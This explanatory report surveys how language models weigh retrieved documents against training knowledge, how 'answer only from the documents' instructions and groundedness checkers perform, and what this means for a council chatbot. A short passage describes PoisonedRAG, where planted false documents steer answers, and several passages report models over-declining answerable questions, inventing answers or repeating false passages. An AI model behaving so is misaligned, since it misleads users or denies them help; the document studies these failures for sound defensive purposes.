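Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, directly tested the effect of a passage's plausibility. They asked a model about each fact in several ways and kept only the facts on which it consistently chose one answer and rejected the other. They then gave it a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. One implausible passage said a dance party caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars.

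The effect was clearest when the model had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction, and only 33.7% with a plausible one.

When the task was to answer only from the passage, models again scored lower if the passage contradicted their training, even though the right answer was whatever the passage stated. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with its training. Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model, scored 87.4% with agreeing passages, 70.2% with plausible contradictions and 41.6% with implausible ones. But Mistral-7B did worse on plausible contradictions than on implausible ones, so plausibility doesn't have the same effect on every model.

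Adding an explanation to a document can also make a model more likely to follow it. When the researchers added explanations to the plausible contradictions, Qwen2.5-14B's score on the passage-only task rose from 70.2% to 85.5%, and its score on the own-knowledge task fell from 25.7% to 4.1%. On passage-only tasks, repeating the original passage until it was about as long as the version with an explanation worked roughly as well.

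The amount of evidence also matters. When Lou and colleagues increased the number of contradicting passages from one to eight, the share of questions on which Llama-3.1-8B gave only the document's answer rose from 49% to 74%. This fits what Chen and colleagues found in 2022 with many passages. A council can make sure that the pages it supplies agree, though publishing eight copies of every price would be impractical.

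Old figures on current pages also need watching. Sun and colleagues describe a study by Kortukov and colleagues, who used real documents and found that a model was more likely to keep its trained answer if that answer appeared anywhere in the text, even in passing. A page that announces "£52, up from £45" could therefore make a model trained on the old price more likely to repeat it. The same study found that models corrected their answers more reliably with real documents than artificial tests had suggested.

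### What the task needs

Sun and colleagues also gave the model different tasks with the same passages. Contradictions had little effect when the task was to copy out the sentence that answered the question. Some models did slightly better with implausible passages, perhaps because the relevant sentence stood out. This suggests that trouble reading the implausible passages probably didn't cause the lower scores elsewhere.

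A model relies on its training much more to explain a rule, apply it to someone's case or choose between interpretations than to copy a sentence, which gives the training more chances to affect the result. A chatbot that quotes the council's price is therefore probably less prone to this problem than one that advises a resident which permit to buy.

The wording of the request can switch a model from following the document to following its training. When Jeripity Venkata kept the false sentence in view but asked the models to answer from their own knowledge, the rate at which they followed the sentence fell to 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude and 12% for Gemini, but only to 51% for Llama and 71% for DeepSeek. Telling them to use only the document raised the rate to about 100% for all five in this test. Gemini had earlier followed the document almost regardless of fame, but its drop to 12% suggests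 that it does so by default, not because it can't recall the facts.

### Why the rates differ so much

Language models differ in how often they prefer documents to their training. Lou and colleagues tested four open models with about 7 to 9 billion weights, using passages made by the 2021 swapping method. The models gave only the document's answer 37% to 53% of the time and only the trained answer 33% to 47% of the time. The remaining replies contained both answers or neither.

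The same Llama model followed the document on 49% of questions in that set, 27% in a second set of misleading passages, and about 81% in a third, so changing the test material moved the rate by more than 50 points. The third set included passages that simply assert something false, such as that Michael Jordan plays football.

The scoring method can also affect how often a model appears to prefer a document over its training. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* reports that Qwen3-8B preferred the document's answer on 88% of the paper's swapped-passage questions, while Lou and colleagues report 37% for the same model on the same collection. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* compares the probabilities the model assigns to two given answers, whereas Lou and colleagues let the model write a reply, then search its first 256 tokens for each answer. Under the second method, a reply that mentions both answers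 counts for neither source. Counting every unclear reply for the document would raise the 37% only to 54%, so the choice of questions or prompts probably contributes to the difference too.

Differences in design may also explain why Jeripity Venkata found that a model almost always followed a document when asked to, while Sun and colleagues found a large loss. In the first study, one short sentence stated the answer outright and the model replied freely. In the second, the model read a longer passage, wrote an explanation, and chose from four options that included its trained answer. The studies also tested different models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The second, harder test looks more like the work of a chatbot that has to interpret guidance, though a chatbot doesn't usually choose from a list that includes the wrong answer.

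The useful figure for an organisation is the one measured on its own model, pages and questions. Jeripity Venkata accepts that the results come from controlled conditions, and cites work by Hagström and colleagues showing that findings from artificial conflicts don't reliably apply to real retrieval systems.

### A shared direction inside the model

Lou and colleagues found evidence that a general mechanism affects whether a model follows its training or a document, rather than a separate one for each fact. They ran questions alone, then again after a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Lyon. They averaged the model's internal lists of numbers at one layer for each condition and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction. Adding a multiple of it to the running total should push the model towards its training, and subtracting it should push the model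 towards the document.

On the swapped passages, pushing Gemma-2-9B towards its training raised the share of answers based only on training from 33% to 81%. Pushing it towards the document raised the share based only on the document from 53% to 65%. Directions computed from random splits of the data had almost no effect, so it is unlikely that just any similar disturbance would produce these changes.

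The direction also transferred. When computed from the swapped passages, it raised the share of Llama's answers that came from training from 16% to 84% on the Michael Jordan set, but changed it by only about three points on another set. So part of the choice between sources seems to be a general leaning across many facts. The researchers report that the effect extends to larger models, but they don't claim to have found the whole mechanism. Their method also needs access to a model's internals, which rules out models that a company offers only as an online service.

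### Answers with no document shown

Taking the documents away is a simple way to see how much training knowledge could enter a model's answers about them. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) did this to check a new benchmark of 2,250 questions about 800 PDF files, including financial reports, government forms and court papers. The question writers were supposed to ask only questions that required the files to answer. The researchers gave six models the test-set questions without the files and told them to guess.

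The models got between 9.1% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 15.2% (GPT-5) right, averaging 11.2%. About 3 points of that average come from luck on questions with two possible answers. The researchers attribute the other 8 points to training. GPT-5 correctly named John F. Sopko as the US inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction in 2014, and gave 1934 as the year the restaurant Chicken Annie's Original opened.

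The 8 points may overstate recall, because some answers can be guessed. GPT-5 also worked out that the Afghan ministry MOTCA was the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, which a well-read person might guess from the letters. A fee of 30% is a round number that a model could guess by chance. On the other hand, most of these files are obscure. Guidance on a national government's website is much more widely copied and discussed, so a model could probably answer a larger share of questions about it unaided. For an organisation's private files, the share should be much smaller.

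This test, like any that removes the documents, shows only what a model can supply without them. That matters most when retrieval fails and the model can still answer, because its answer may be out of date.

Models can also still reproduce exact wording from their training when a document is added to the prompt. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 random stretches of web text and gave three open models the beginning of each. They calculated the probability that a model would reproduce the next 32 tokens exactly when the beginning appeared alone, after a related passage, or after an unrelated one. They counted a continuation as extractable if its probability was above about one in nine million. That threshold corresponds to an average probability of about 61% for each token, and an attacker who can make millions of attempts could recover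 the text.

With 128 tokens of opening text, Llama-3-8B could continue 659 of the samples with no added passage and 672 with a related one, and these were largely the same samples. With only 32 tokens, it could continue 116 with no added passage and 95 with a related one, and the two groups overlapped less.

The changes went in both directions. Adding a passage about Alaska's income tax made one model much less likely to complete an old US report on personal income. Adding a discussion of words for people who love silence made Llama much more likely to continue Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", enough to cross the threshold. Most of the changes were in borderline cases like these. An added passage hardly affects how likely a model is to complete the text it has memorised most firmly.

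The experiment tested word-for-word copying, and most users don't begin by typing a hundred tokens of a web page. Formatting the input as a chat also greatly reduced the measured memorisation. The results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary chatbot recites its training data, but they show that putting a relevant passage in the input doesn't remove what the weights contain.

### When following the document is the mistake

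A model that always follows its documents will also follow the wrong ones. Ye and colleagues identify both trusting poor passages too much and ignoring important ones as failures, and reducing one can easily increase the other. Every supplied sentence in Jeripity Venkata's experiment was false, so the high rates in the table show how often models repeated false statements, even about subjects they were likely to know. The same rates would be good if the supplied text were right.

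An operator might accept a model repeating an error from the organisation's own page, because the organisation is responsible for the page and can correct it. An error is harder to accept when the search returns the wrong page. If a council's chatbot retrieves an archived price list, a model that defers completely to the documents will quote an old price even if its training included the new one. The model's training knowledge would have helped the resident in that case, although the answer would no longer have come from the documents.

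Even an irrelevant passage can interfere with a model's answers. Jeripity Venkata cites a study by Cheng and colleagues that added an unrelated passage to the input. In over 60% of cases, models then stopped giving an answer they had known. Mohsin and colleagues report that a single irrelevant passage can reduce accuracy by up to 30%.

Attackers can also exploit a model's deference to documents. Mohsin and colleagues describe PoisonedRAG, an attack in which researchers added five false documents per target question to a collection of millions. About 90% of the attacks produced the answer the researchers had chosen. A collection that only the organisation can edit is much less exposed than one that takes in public comments or outside web pages.

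When the supplied pages disagree, following the documents doesn't settle which answer to give. Sun and colleagues gave models one passage that matched their training and another that plausibly contradicted it, and asked for an answer reflecting both. Four small open models selected exactly the right pair of answers in about 1% of cases or fewer. If one council page still gives £45 and another gives £52, the useful reply is that the pages conflict. A model that picks either price can still cite a page that supports it.

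## Telling a model to use only the documents

Operators who want a chatbot to use only their documents usually start by telling it to. One version, used in GOV.UK Chat, is an instruction to ignore the training data. A more common wording is "answer using only the provided context". Such an instruction is very easy to add and has a large effect on what models write, though nothing in the system enforces it.

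### How an instruction changes an answer

The instruction is text in the same input as the documents and the question. It has an effect because developers take a model that can already predict text, train it further on examples of instructions with good replies, and reward it for following instructions. Many developers also train their models to give the operator's system prompt more weight than the user's messages.

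A database can enforce a restriction because it checks a user's permissions before returning a record. A language model has no such check between the prompt and its weights. Training sets the weights before the model receives the instruction, and the weights that hold an old parking price also hold the model's English and its tendency to follow instructions. The instruction can only make some replies more likely and others less likely.

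Suppose the council's search misses the page with the permit price. In this invented example, the model can either answer £45, a price it learned in training, or say that the guidance gives no price. Without an instruction, £45 scores 6 and the statement scores 4, so the model answers £45 about 88% of the time. An instruction that adds four points to the statement cuts the share of £45 answers to 12%. But if the model learned the old price more strongly, so that £45 scores 9, it still answers £45 73% of the time with the same instruction.

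### Taking the facts away

A simple way to test whether a model follows the instruction is to remove the facts and see whether it still answers. Canedo (2026) did this in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, using 125 questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. Canedo tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash.

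In the normal condition, Canedo gave each model a question and about fifty short facts, such as the country a university is in. Canedo used a strict prompt to tell the model to answer "using only the provided facts" and to list the facts it used, and a permissive prompt to invite it to combine the facts with its own knowledge. In other runs, Canedo replaced the facts with the line "No facts are available" or the facts for a different question.

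The scores are F1 scores, which measure how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. Precision (P) is the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer, recall (R) is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If the correct answer is "South Korea" and the model writes "Korea", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. An average of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean the model got exactly 30% of questions right. A model that declines to answer scores about zero.

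| Facts in the prompt | Told to use only the facts | Free to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The right facts | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| No facts | 0.035 | 0.299 |
| Another question's facts | 0.005 | 0.231 |

When models were given no facts, the strict prompt cut the score they could reach from training by about 88%. They knew many of the answers but mostly didn't give them. A differently worded strict prompt ("Base your answer exclusively on the facts provided below") lowered the score further, to 0.019, so the effect doesn't depend on one particular wording.

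Since the input contained no facts, any correct answers behind the remaining 0.035 must have come from training or guessing, and some of that score may be chance word overlap. When the prompt contained another question's facts, the score under the strict instruction was almost zero. Canedo attributes this to models declining to answer, which is plausible, but a wrong answer based on those facts would also score zero.

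With the permissive prompt and the wrong facts, models scored 0.551 on questions they could answer without any facts and 0.006 on the rest, so nearly all of the overall score of 0.231 came from knowledge learned in training. GPT-5 scored 0.387 in this condition and Haiku only 0.027, so some models made little use of their own knowledge even when the prompt allowed it.

Canedo describes some flaws in the comparison. The 0.299 comes from a third, plainer prompt that told models to answer to the best of their knowledge, so the prompts behind the two figures in that row differ by more than one sentence. The strict prompt also requires a fixed format beginning with "Answer:", which the scoring software reads more easily than the free-form replies the permissive prompt allows.

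This doesn't affect the scores without facts, but it makes the comparison in the top row unreliable. When the software had a backup method for reading free-form replies, the strict prompt appeared to lower the score by 0.045. Without the backup, it appeared to raise the score by 0.039. Both differences were statistically significant. Canedo concludes that the experiment can't measure how much the instruction lowers scores when the model has the right facts, which is what most operators would like to know.

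The scores also don't show that answers given with the right facts depended on those facts. Models under the strict prompt rarely answered unless the input contained relevant facts, but when it did, they could still have recalled the answer from training. To rule this out, Canedo would have needed to supply facts on the right subject with the answer changed, as Abbas and colleagues did with dates.

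The lists of evidence also suggest that models didn't follow the strict prompt perfectly. The models were supposed to quote only supplied facts, but when the facts were in plain prose, about 10% of the quoted lines matched nothing in the input. Some of these may be paraphrases that the matching software missed, since Canedo found and corrected one such fault for another format.

Having the answer in the input helped most. When Canedo kept the facts needed to reach the answer and replaced all the others with facts from an unrelated question, F1 changed by only 0.003. An operator who wants the model to rely on the documents may therefore do better to retrieve more passages, even if some are useless, than to trim the results and lose the one that matters. However, the experiment used hand-built sets of facts, and a real search engine may return more distracting material.

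### Relevant documents without the answer

The hardest case for an instruction to use only the documents is a page on nearly the right subject. A search engine usually returns the closest passages it has, even if none answers the question, so a resident who asks about a motorcycle permit may get the council's page on car permits. The message "No facts are available" is almost an instruction to decline, but the page on car permits gives the model material for an answer.

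*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls documents sufficient if they contain enough information for a plausible, definite answer to the question. The answer needn't be true, so someone can judge sufficiency without knowing the correct answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the document sufficient.

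They labelled 115 difficult questions by hand and found that the documents were insufficient for 45% of them. Three leading models of 2024 had the following results on those questions.

| Model | Declined | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62% | 15% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% | 37% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Each model declined at least half the time, but Gemini and Claude gave a wrong answer on more than a third of the questions. The table covers only about fifty questions, and the researchers didn't compare different instructions, so the results don't show how much a strict prompt would have helped.

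Adding documents also made models less likely to decline overall. Gemini's rate of declining fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is intended, since a model that has found the answer should give it. But Joren and colleagues suspect that having any documents makes a model more confident, and the wrong answers in the table fit that explanation.

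On larger sets of questions, leading models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the documents were insufficient. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the model used knowledge from training to fill a gap in the documents. One question asked which role an actress in a certain film had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The documents named the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles, so the model had to know the role already.

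Joren and colleagues count this as a success, because their ideal system combines documents with the model's own knowledge and declines to answer only when the two together aren't enough. A council that promises answers only from its own pages would have to count the same reply as a failure, even though the resident got the right information. Readers can't compare test scores for document chatbots until they know which of these goals the testers had.

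### Whether newer models decline

In later research, how often models decline varies widely with what is wrong with the documents and how the model has to reply. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small open models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights. Every prompt included an instruction to use only the provided context, and one version added a rule to decline if the context didn't contain enough information.

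Setiawan gave the models five passages that the search had ranked highly but that lacked the answer. With the extra rule, a single sentence explicitly permitting them to decline, the models answered at most 1% of the time. Without the rule, two of the models stayed below 4%, but the smallest answered 26.7% of one set of questions.

That sentence also made models answer fewer questions when the documents did contain the answer. They answered 91.7% of these questions without it and 79.3% with it. Just over half of the lost answers had been wrong, but nearly 46% had been correct.

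The rule was much less effective when the document was false. Setiawan edited passages to support a wrong answer, for example by replacing the singer Tami Lynn with the actress Anne Archer, and models with the rule still answered 41.6% of the questions. Asking them to reason step by step first lowered this only to 37.8%. Setiawan counts every answer here as a failure, but a model that names Anne Archer has followed the rule, which is to check whether the passage contains an answer. Only about 4% of the answers gave the true name, but the models knew just 12% of these answers without documents, so this is little evidence of how well the rule stops models from using their training knowledge.

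The reply format may also partly explain the near-perfect rates for missing answers. Every reply had a field in which the model had to choose between "answer" and "abstain". Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, shows how much such an option can matter. In that experiment, notes carried over from an earlier conversation recorded a wrong total, such as $55, without the prices behind it. Some models declined to give a total. When Kwon required them to fill in a field that had no option to decline, the same models entered the wrong total 72% to 100% of the time. A chatbot whose software expects an answer in every reply could have the same problem, whatever instructions its prompt contains.

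Subtler gaps are harder for models to handle. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that models could answer from the documents and altered them so that a careful reader would decline. In one kind of alteration, the document gave two people's salaries and the question asked for the average income of the whole city. With a single document, Claude 4 Sonnet did best of more than 30 models, declining for the right reason in 73.0% of cases. With several documents, DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet dropped to 36.1%.

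These scores understate how often models declined, because a model that declined but gave the wrong reason got no credit. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases in which it should have declined, but it also declined more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. An operator who tested only unanswerable questions could easily mistake that caution for good behaviour. Muhamed and colleagues found that neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably helped, though they think developers can train the skill.

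Training a model to decline when it lacks the answer can also backfire. Joren and colleagues trained a small Mistral model on examples in which a fifth of the answers were "I don't know". On one set of questions, it then declined at most about 2% of the time, down from 11.8%. They got better results by leaving the model unchanged and using separate software to withhold some answers, based on the model's confidence and whether the documents were sufficient. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 10%.

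### Inventions, which come from neither source

A model that answers when the documents don't contain the answer may be inventing it rather than recalling it from training. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, separated the two by using software to generate documents from a database of invented people, organisations and facts. Some questions were about things that appeared nowhere in the documents. The model's training couldn't have covered them either, so any specific answer was made up. Other questions were about details that a particular document left out.

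Roig tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When the documents filled about 32,000 tokens, the best model made up answers to 1.19% of these questions. Other strong models did so 5% to 7% of the time, and DeepSeek V3 about 29%. With 200,000 tokens of documents, every model tested at that length made up answers more than 10% of the time. Roig works for a company that sells AI systems to businesses, but the scoring is mechanical and the raw outputs are public.

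The models that were best at finding facts in the documents weren't always the best at flagging that a fact was missing. The council would therefore miss this problem if it tested only questions that its pages answer. The results also suggest giving the model a few relevant passages instead of every page the council has, as long as the search doesn't leave out the passage with the answer.

An operator who sees a wrong price might blame old training data when the model has invented the price. The instruction to use only the documents should discourage both outdated and invented prices, since neither are in the documents. But updating the model's training data would help only with outdated prices, and tests for memorised facts would miss invented ones.

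### Products sold as tied to their sources

Few studies have measured commercial products that promise to keep to a set of documents. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three legal research tools that spring. The tools' makers had made strong claims about them; Thomson Reuters, for example, wrote that its Ask Practical Law AI "only returns information from" its own collection of legal guidance.

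The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the tests, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. They checked each answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, didn't address the question or gave no source for its main claims.

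| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working without documents, but Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI also answered fewer of the questions. When those two did answer, they weren't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. The rates show that the makers' claims were too strong at the time, but they don't describe ordinary use today, because the questions were deliberately hard and the companies have since changed their products.

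Magesh and colleagues could see which documents each tool had retrieved, but not the exact passages the model received. Errors in reasoning about the documents contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers and 28% of Lexis+ AI's. Poor retrieval contributed to 20% of Westlaw's and 47% of Lexis+ AI's. Many others relied on a source that didn't apply, such as an overruled case. Their list of causes has no category for claims the model recalled from training, because nobody could identify those from the outside.

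In one misreading, Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' full rights over what they made in the online game *Second Life*. The passage it cited was describing a promise by the defendant, the game's maker. The model used the document but attributed its words to the wrong party, an error that an instruction to use only the documents does not address.

The source of another error is less clear. Asked when the "undue burden" test applies to abortion laws, Ask Practical Law AI described the test as current law, although the US Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. All three articles it cited discussed the change. The model may have repeated the old rule from its training data, which would have contained decades of text stating it, or it may equally have picked up a sentence in the articles about what the law used to be. Changing the articles and asking again could help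 show which happened, but only the company could do that.

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared general chatbots with NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads and cites them. The researchers collected 300 news articles, court documents and academic papers about the proposed US ban on TikTok, and asked the tools five questions about sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents. ChatGPT accepted at most 100, so they did not test it on the largest set.

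NotebookLM made at least one unsupported claim in 2 of its 15 answers, or 13%, compared with 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini. With so few answers, and one person judging them, the difference could be partly luck. The tools also used different models and handled the documents differently, so the result doesn't justify crediting NotebookLM's citations alone, as Hagar and colleagues tend to do.

Most of the errors weren't invented facts or numbers. For example, the tools took a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers from the documents and stated it as fact. They also described an article as "written for a general audience" when it didn't mention an audience, probably drawing on what the model had learned about how articles are written. ChatGPT described the ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, though nothing in the document it cited supported that. The claim could have come from training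 or another document, or ChatGPT could have invented it.

### Good enough, or no guarantee

The instruction arguably works well enough for ordinary use. It removed most of the recall in Canedo's test. In Setiawan's, the instruction combined with an explicit option to decline nearly eliminated answers from irrelevant passages. In the earlier experiment by Jeripity Venkata, five recent models told to use only a single sentence almost always followed it. Many errors in real products seem to come from bad retrieval or careless reading, so an operator may gain more by fixing those than by worrying about what the model remembers.

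But these results are averages on particular questions, and the instruction worked best when it was easiest to follow. It's much clearer that an answer is missing when the input contains no facts than when it contains a page on nearly the right subject. On Sun and colleagues' harder passage-only task, GPT-5.2 did much worse when the passage implausibly contradicted the model's training. The newest models in the experiments on missing answers are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Those may well do better, but they also have more facts from training to recall.

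Even a low rate of claims from training can affect many answers. At a hypothetical rate of one in a hundred, 150 of GOV.UK Chat's first 15,000 answers would have included such a claim. Many of those claims would have been true, and most users would never have noticed them. An operator who promises only that answers are usually right could accept this, as long as false ones are rare and do little harm. But it would be unacceptable to an operator who promises that answers come only from the guidance, because a single such claim breaks that promise and the prompt can't rule it out.

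An operator can roughly estimate how often its own chatbot goes beyond the documents by turning off retrieval, leaving the instruction in place and asking a few hundred real questions. Any specific answer is then a recollection, an invention or a guess. The operator should repeat the test with pages on the right subject but with the answer removed, which is closer to what happens when a search fails. Both tests must use the same prompt and reply format. In an early comparison, Canedo gave the strict prompt only to the models that had facts, concluded that the facts made them worse on difficult questions, and later had to retract the finding.

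## Checking an answer against the documents

A model may not follow an instruction to answer only from its documents, so an operator can add a groundedness checker, which compares each answer with the documents before the user sees it.

### From claims to a verdict

Suppose the council's chatbot tells a resident that a permit costs £52 a year and arrives within five days. A checker that works claim by claim splits this into two statements, one about the price and one about delivery. It compares each statement with the council's page and scores how likely it is to follow from the page. If the page gives the price but no delivery time, the price might score 0.97 and the delivery time 0.10. The checker flags any statement that scores below a threshold the operator sets, say 0.5, and the software blocks the answer, rewrites it or adds a warning.

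*GSAR* (2026) describes RAGAS, a scoring method that splits answers this way and reports the share of statements that the documents support. The permit answer would get 50%. This score is useful for comparing chatbots but makes a poor filter, because a ten-sentence answer with one invented price would still get 90%.

Commercial and open-source checkers implement these steps differently. In NVIDIA's *Guardrails Library*, the fact-checking rail prompts a model for a yes or no on the whole answer, without splitting it first. The software converts this verdict to 1 or 0 and refuses to respond if the result is below 0.5. Moving the threshold between 0 and 1 would change nothing, so an operator who wants a stricter check has to change the prompt or the model. Developers also have to switch the check on for each kind of message that needs it.

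Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a check that scores how well the documents support an answer. If the score is below the operator's threshold, the check blocks the answer and sends a preset message instead. AWS suggests a high threshold for uses such as finance. The check also scores whether the answer is relevant to the question. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the service's "Classic" tier does not support conversational use, so a chatbot needs the "Standard" tier.

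Microsoft's checker can rewrite an answer. In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the answer names the latest product as SuperWidget v2.1, and the software changes this to v2.2 to match the source. Rewriting keeps answers that a block would discard, but it can only repair what the checker flags. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an experiment in which the detector missed 203 answers where people had marked an error, so the software never tried to fix them. About a fifth of the answers the detector flagged had no marked error.

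### Three ways to build a checker

One option is an entailment model, usually a small language model that classifies whether a source entails a statement, contradicts it or does neither. A checker treats the statement as unsupported unless the source entails it. The council's page would contradict a price of £45 and would neither entail nor contradict delivery in five days. Microsoft built its checker this way in 2024 because developers who asked a general model whether an answer was grounded were missing too many unsupported claims.

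A developer can also train a checker on answers that people have already labeled. One such checker, LettuceDetect, identifies the unsupported words in an answer. Entailment models need training too, so the distinction between them and these checkers is loose. A newer kind of trained model, the decision model, takes a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each without writing any text.

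The easiest option is a second call to a general model, as in NVIDIA's rail. This approach needs no training data, and the operator can change the rules by editing a prompt.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, ran all three kinds on the same 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked the unsupported parts of answers by six older models. Their score is the probability that a method ranks a random unsupported answer as more suspect than a random supported one, so 0.5 is guessing. LettuceDetect scored 0.864, the entailment-style checker MiniCheck 0.663, and a small general model 0.661. But LettuceDetect was trained on other answers from RAGTruth. The general models were all small, with at most 14 billion weights, and were tested with a single untuned prompt. One of them did worse than guessing. The result therefore supports training a checker on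 the kind of answers it will check more than it supports trained checkers in general. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found that leading general models were among the best checkers when the prompt included a few worked examples, though they cost much more to run.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared two more recent systems, Jev (a commercial decision model) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 495 claims. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported claims that a checker keeps and the share of unsupported claims that it catches, so a checker that passed everything would score 50%.

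| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Unsupported claims let through | 23% | 14% |
| Supported claims rejected | 18% | 27% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.05 | $8.93 |

The rates of rejected claims follow from the other figures. The balanced accuracies are averages over eleven sets of claims, so they don't match the pooled rates exactly. The two systems look equal on the usual measure, but GPT-6 Astra missed far fewer unsupported claims and rejected far more supported ones. An operator could make Jev stricter by requiring a higher probability before it accepts a claim. GPT-6 Astra's users can't adjust it this way because OpenAI doesn't release the probabilities behind its verdicts.

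### How accurate checkers are now

The main public test is LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven collections of claims that people have checked against a document. In November 2026, the best systems reached a balanced accuracy of about 79.5% on its 29,320 test claims. One of them is GauntletScore, which sends questions about each claim to up to three models from different companies and combines the answers by a fixed rule. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that it kept 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones, averaged over the collections. They sell the system but have published its verdict on every claim, so anyone can recompute the score.

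The average conceals large differences between kinds of text.

| Collection | What the claims come from | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Answers and summaries written from documents | 85% | 91% |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 90% | 89% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences and their citations | 71% | 93% |
| AggreFact-CNN | Summaries of full news articles | 95% | 58% |
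| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 61% | 60% |

Of the benchmarks, RAGTruth is probably the closest match to a chatbot like the council's. GauntletScore and the other leading systems did only a little better than guessing on ExpertQA.

Some of the checkers' apparent errors may be mistakes in the test. Seo and colleagues found that about 16% of the examples they took from 14 fact-checking benchmarks were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, enough to change which checkers ranked highest. The labels are also public, so they may have been in a checker's training data.

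Checking a long answer as a whole seems to be harder. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that asks models to write long answers from a document, uses other models as judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) compares several candidate judges for the benchmark's second version with human ratings of 320 answers. The published rates imply that people accepted 252 of the answers and rejected 68. The second version uses two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 bad answers and wrongly rejected 42 of the 252 good ones, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly rejected 69.

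Choosing by overall accuracy would have favoured a much worse filter. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human ratings on 81% of answers, more than any other judge, but it did so by accepting nearly everything, and it caught only 10 of the 68 bad answers. Newer models may well judge better, but a vendor's claim that a checker is "81% accurate" means little without separate rates for good and bad answers.

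### Errors that get through

Checkers often miss a single wrong detail in a text that is otherwise right. The news summaries in AggreFact-CNN contain many such errors, including wrong times, wrong quantities and two sides swapped. One of GauntletScore's component models checked each summary as a whole and caught 21 of the 57 unsupported ones. The full system caught 33, partly because it also checked the summaries sentence by sentence. An operator whose documents contain many prices and dates has good reason to split answers into sentences before checking them.

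Checkers can also be less accurate on the most important part of an answer. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 1,913 Japanese claims, using web pages as evidence. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. If the same holds for a council's chatbot, a checker would be less reliable on the price of the permit than on background information.

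Checkers also reject good answers. Hobbs and Hinson had AI agents read a sample of GauntletScore's errors on Wikipedia sentences and found that it had mostly been too strict, rejecting fair paraphrases or sentences with a trivial missing detail. No person checked the results, so they are only a rough guide.

### What happens to 10,000 answers

A checker's effect depends on how many answers are bad to begin with. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 5% of them, or 500, contain an unsupported claim. Suppose the checker catches 85% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

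It catches 425 bad answers and misses 75. It also flags 475 of the 9,500 good ones. In total it blocks 900 answers, more than half of them wrongly. Of the 9,100 answers that reach users, 75 contain an unsupported claim, so the share has fallen from 5% to about 0.8%. In general, if p is the share of bad answers, c the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, then

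bad share after filtering = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Changing the threshold trades misses against false blocks. The rates in this table are invented, but real checkers make the same kind of trade.

| Threshold | Bad answers caught | Good answers flagged | Total blocked | Share of blocks that are wrong | Bad share of delivered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 1% | 395 | 24% | 2.1% |
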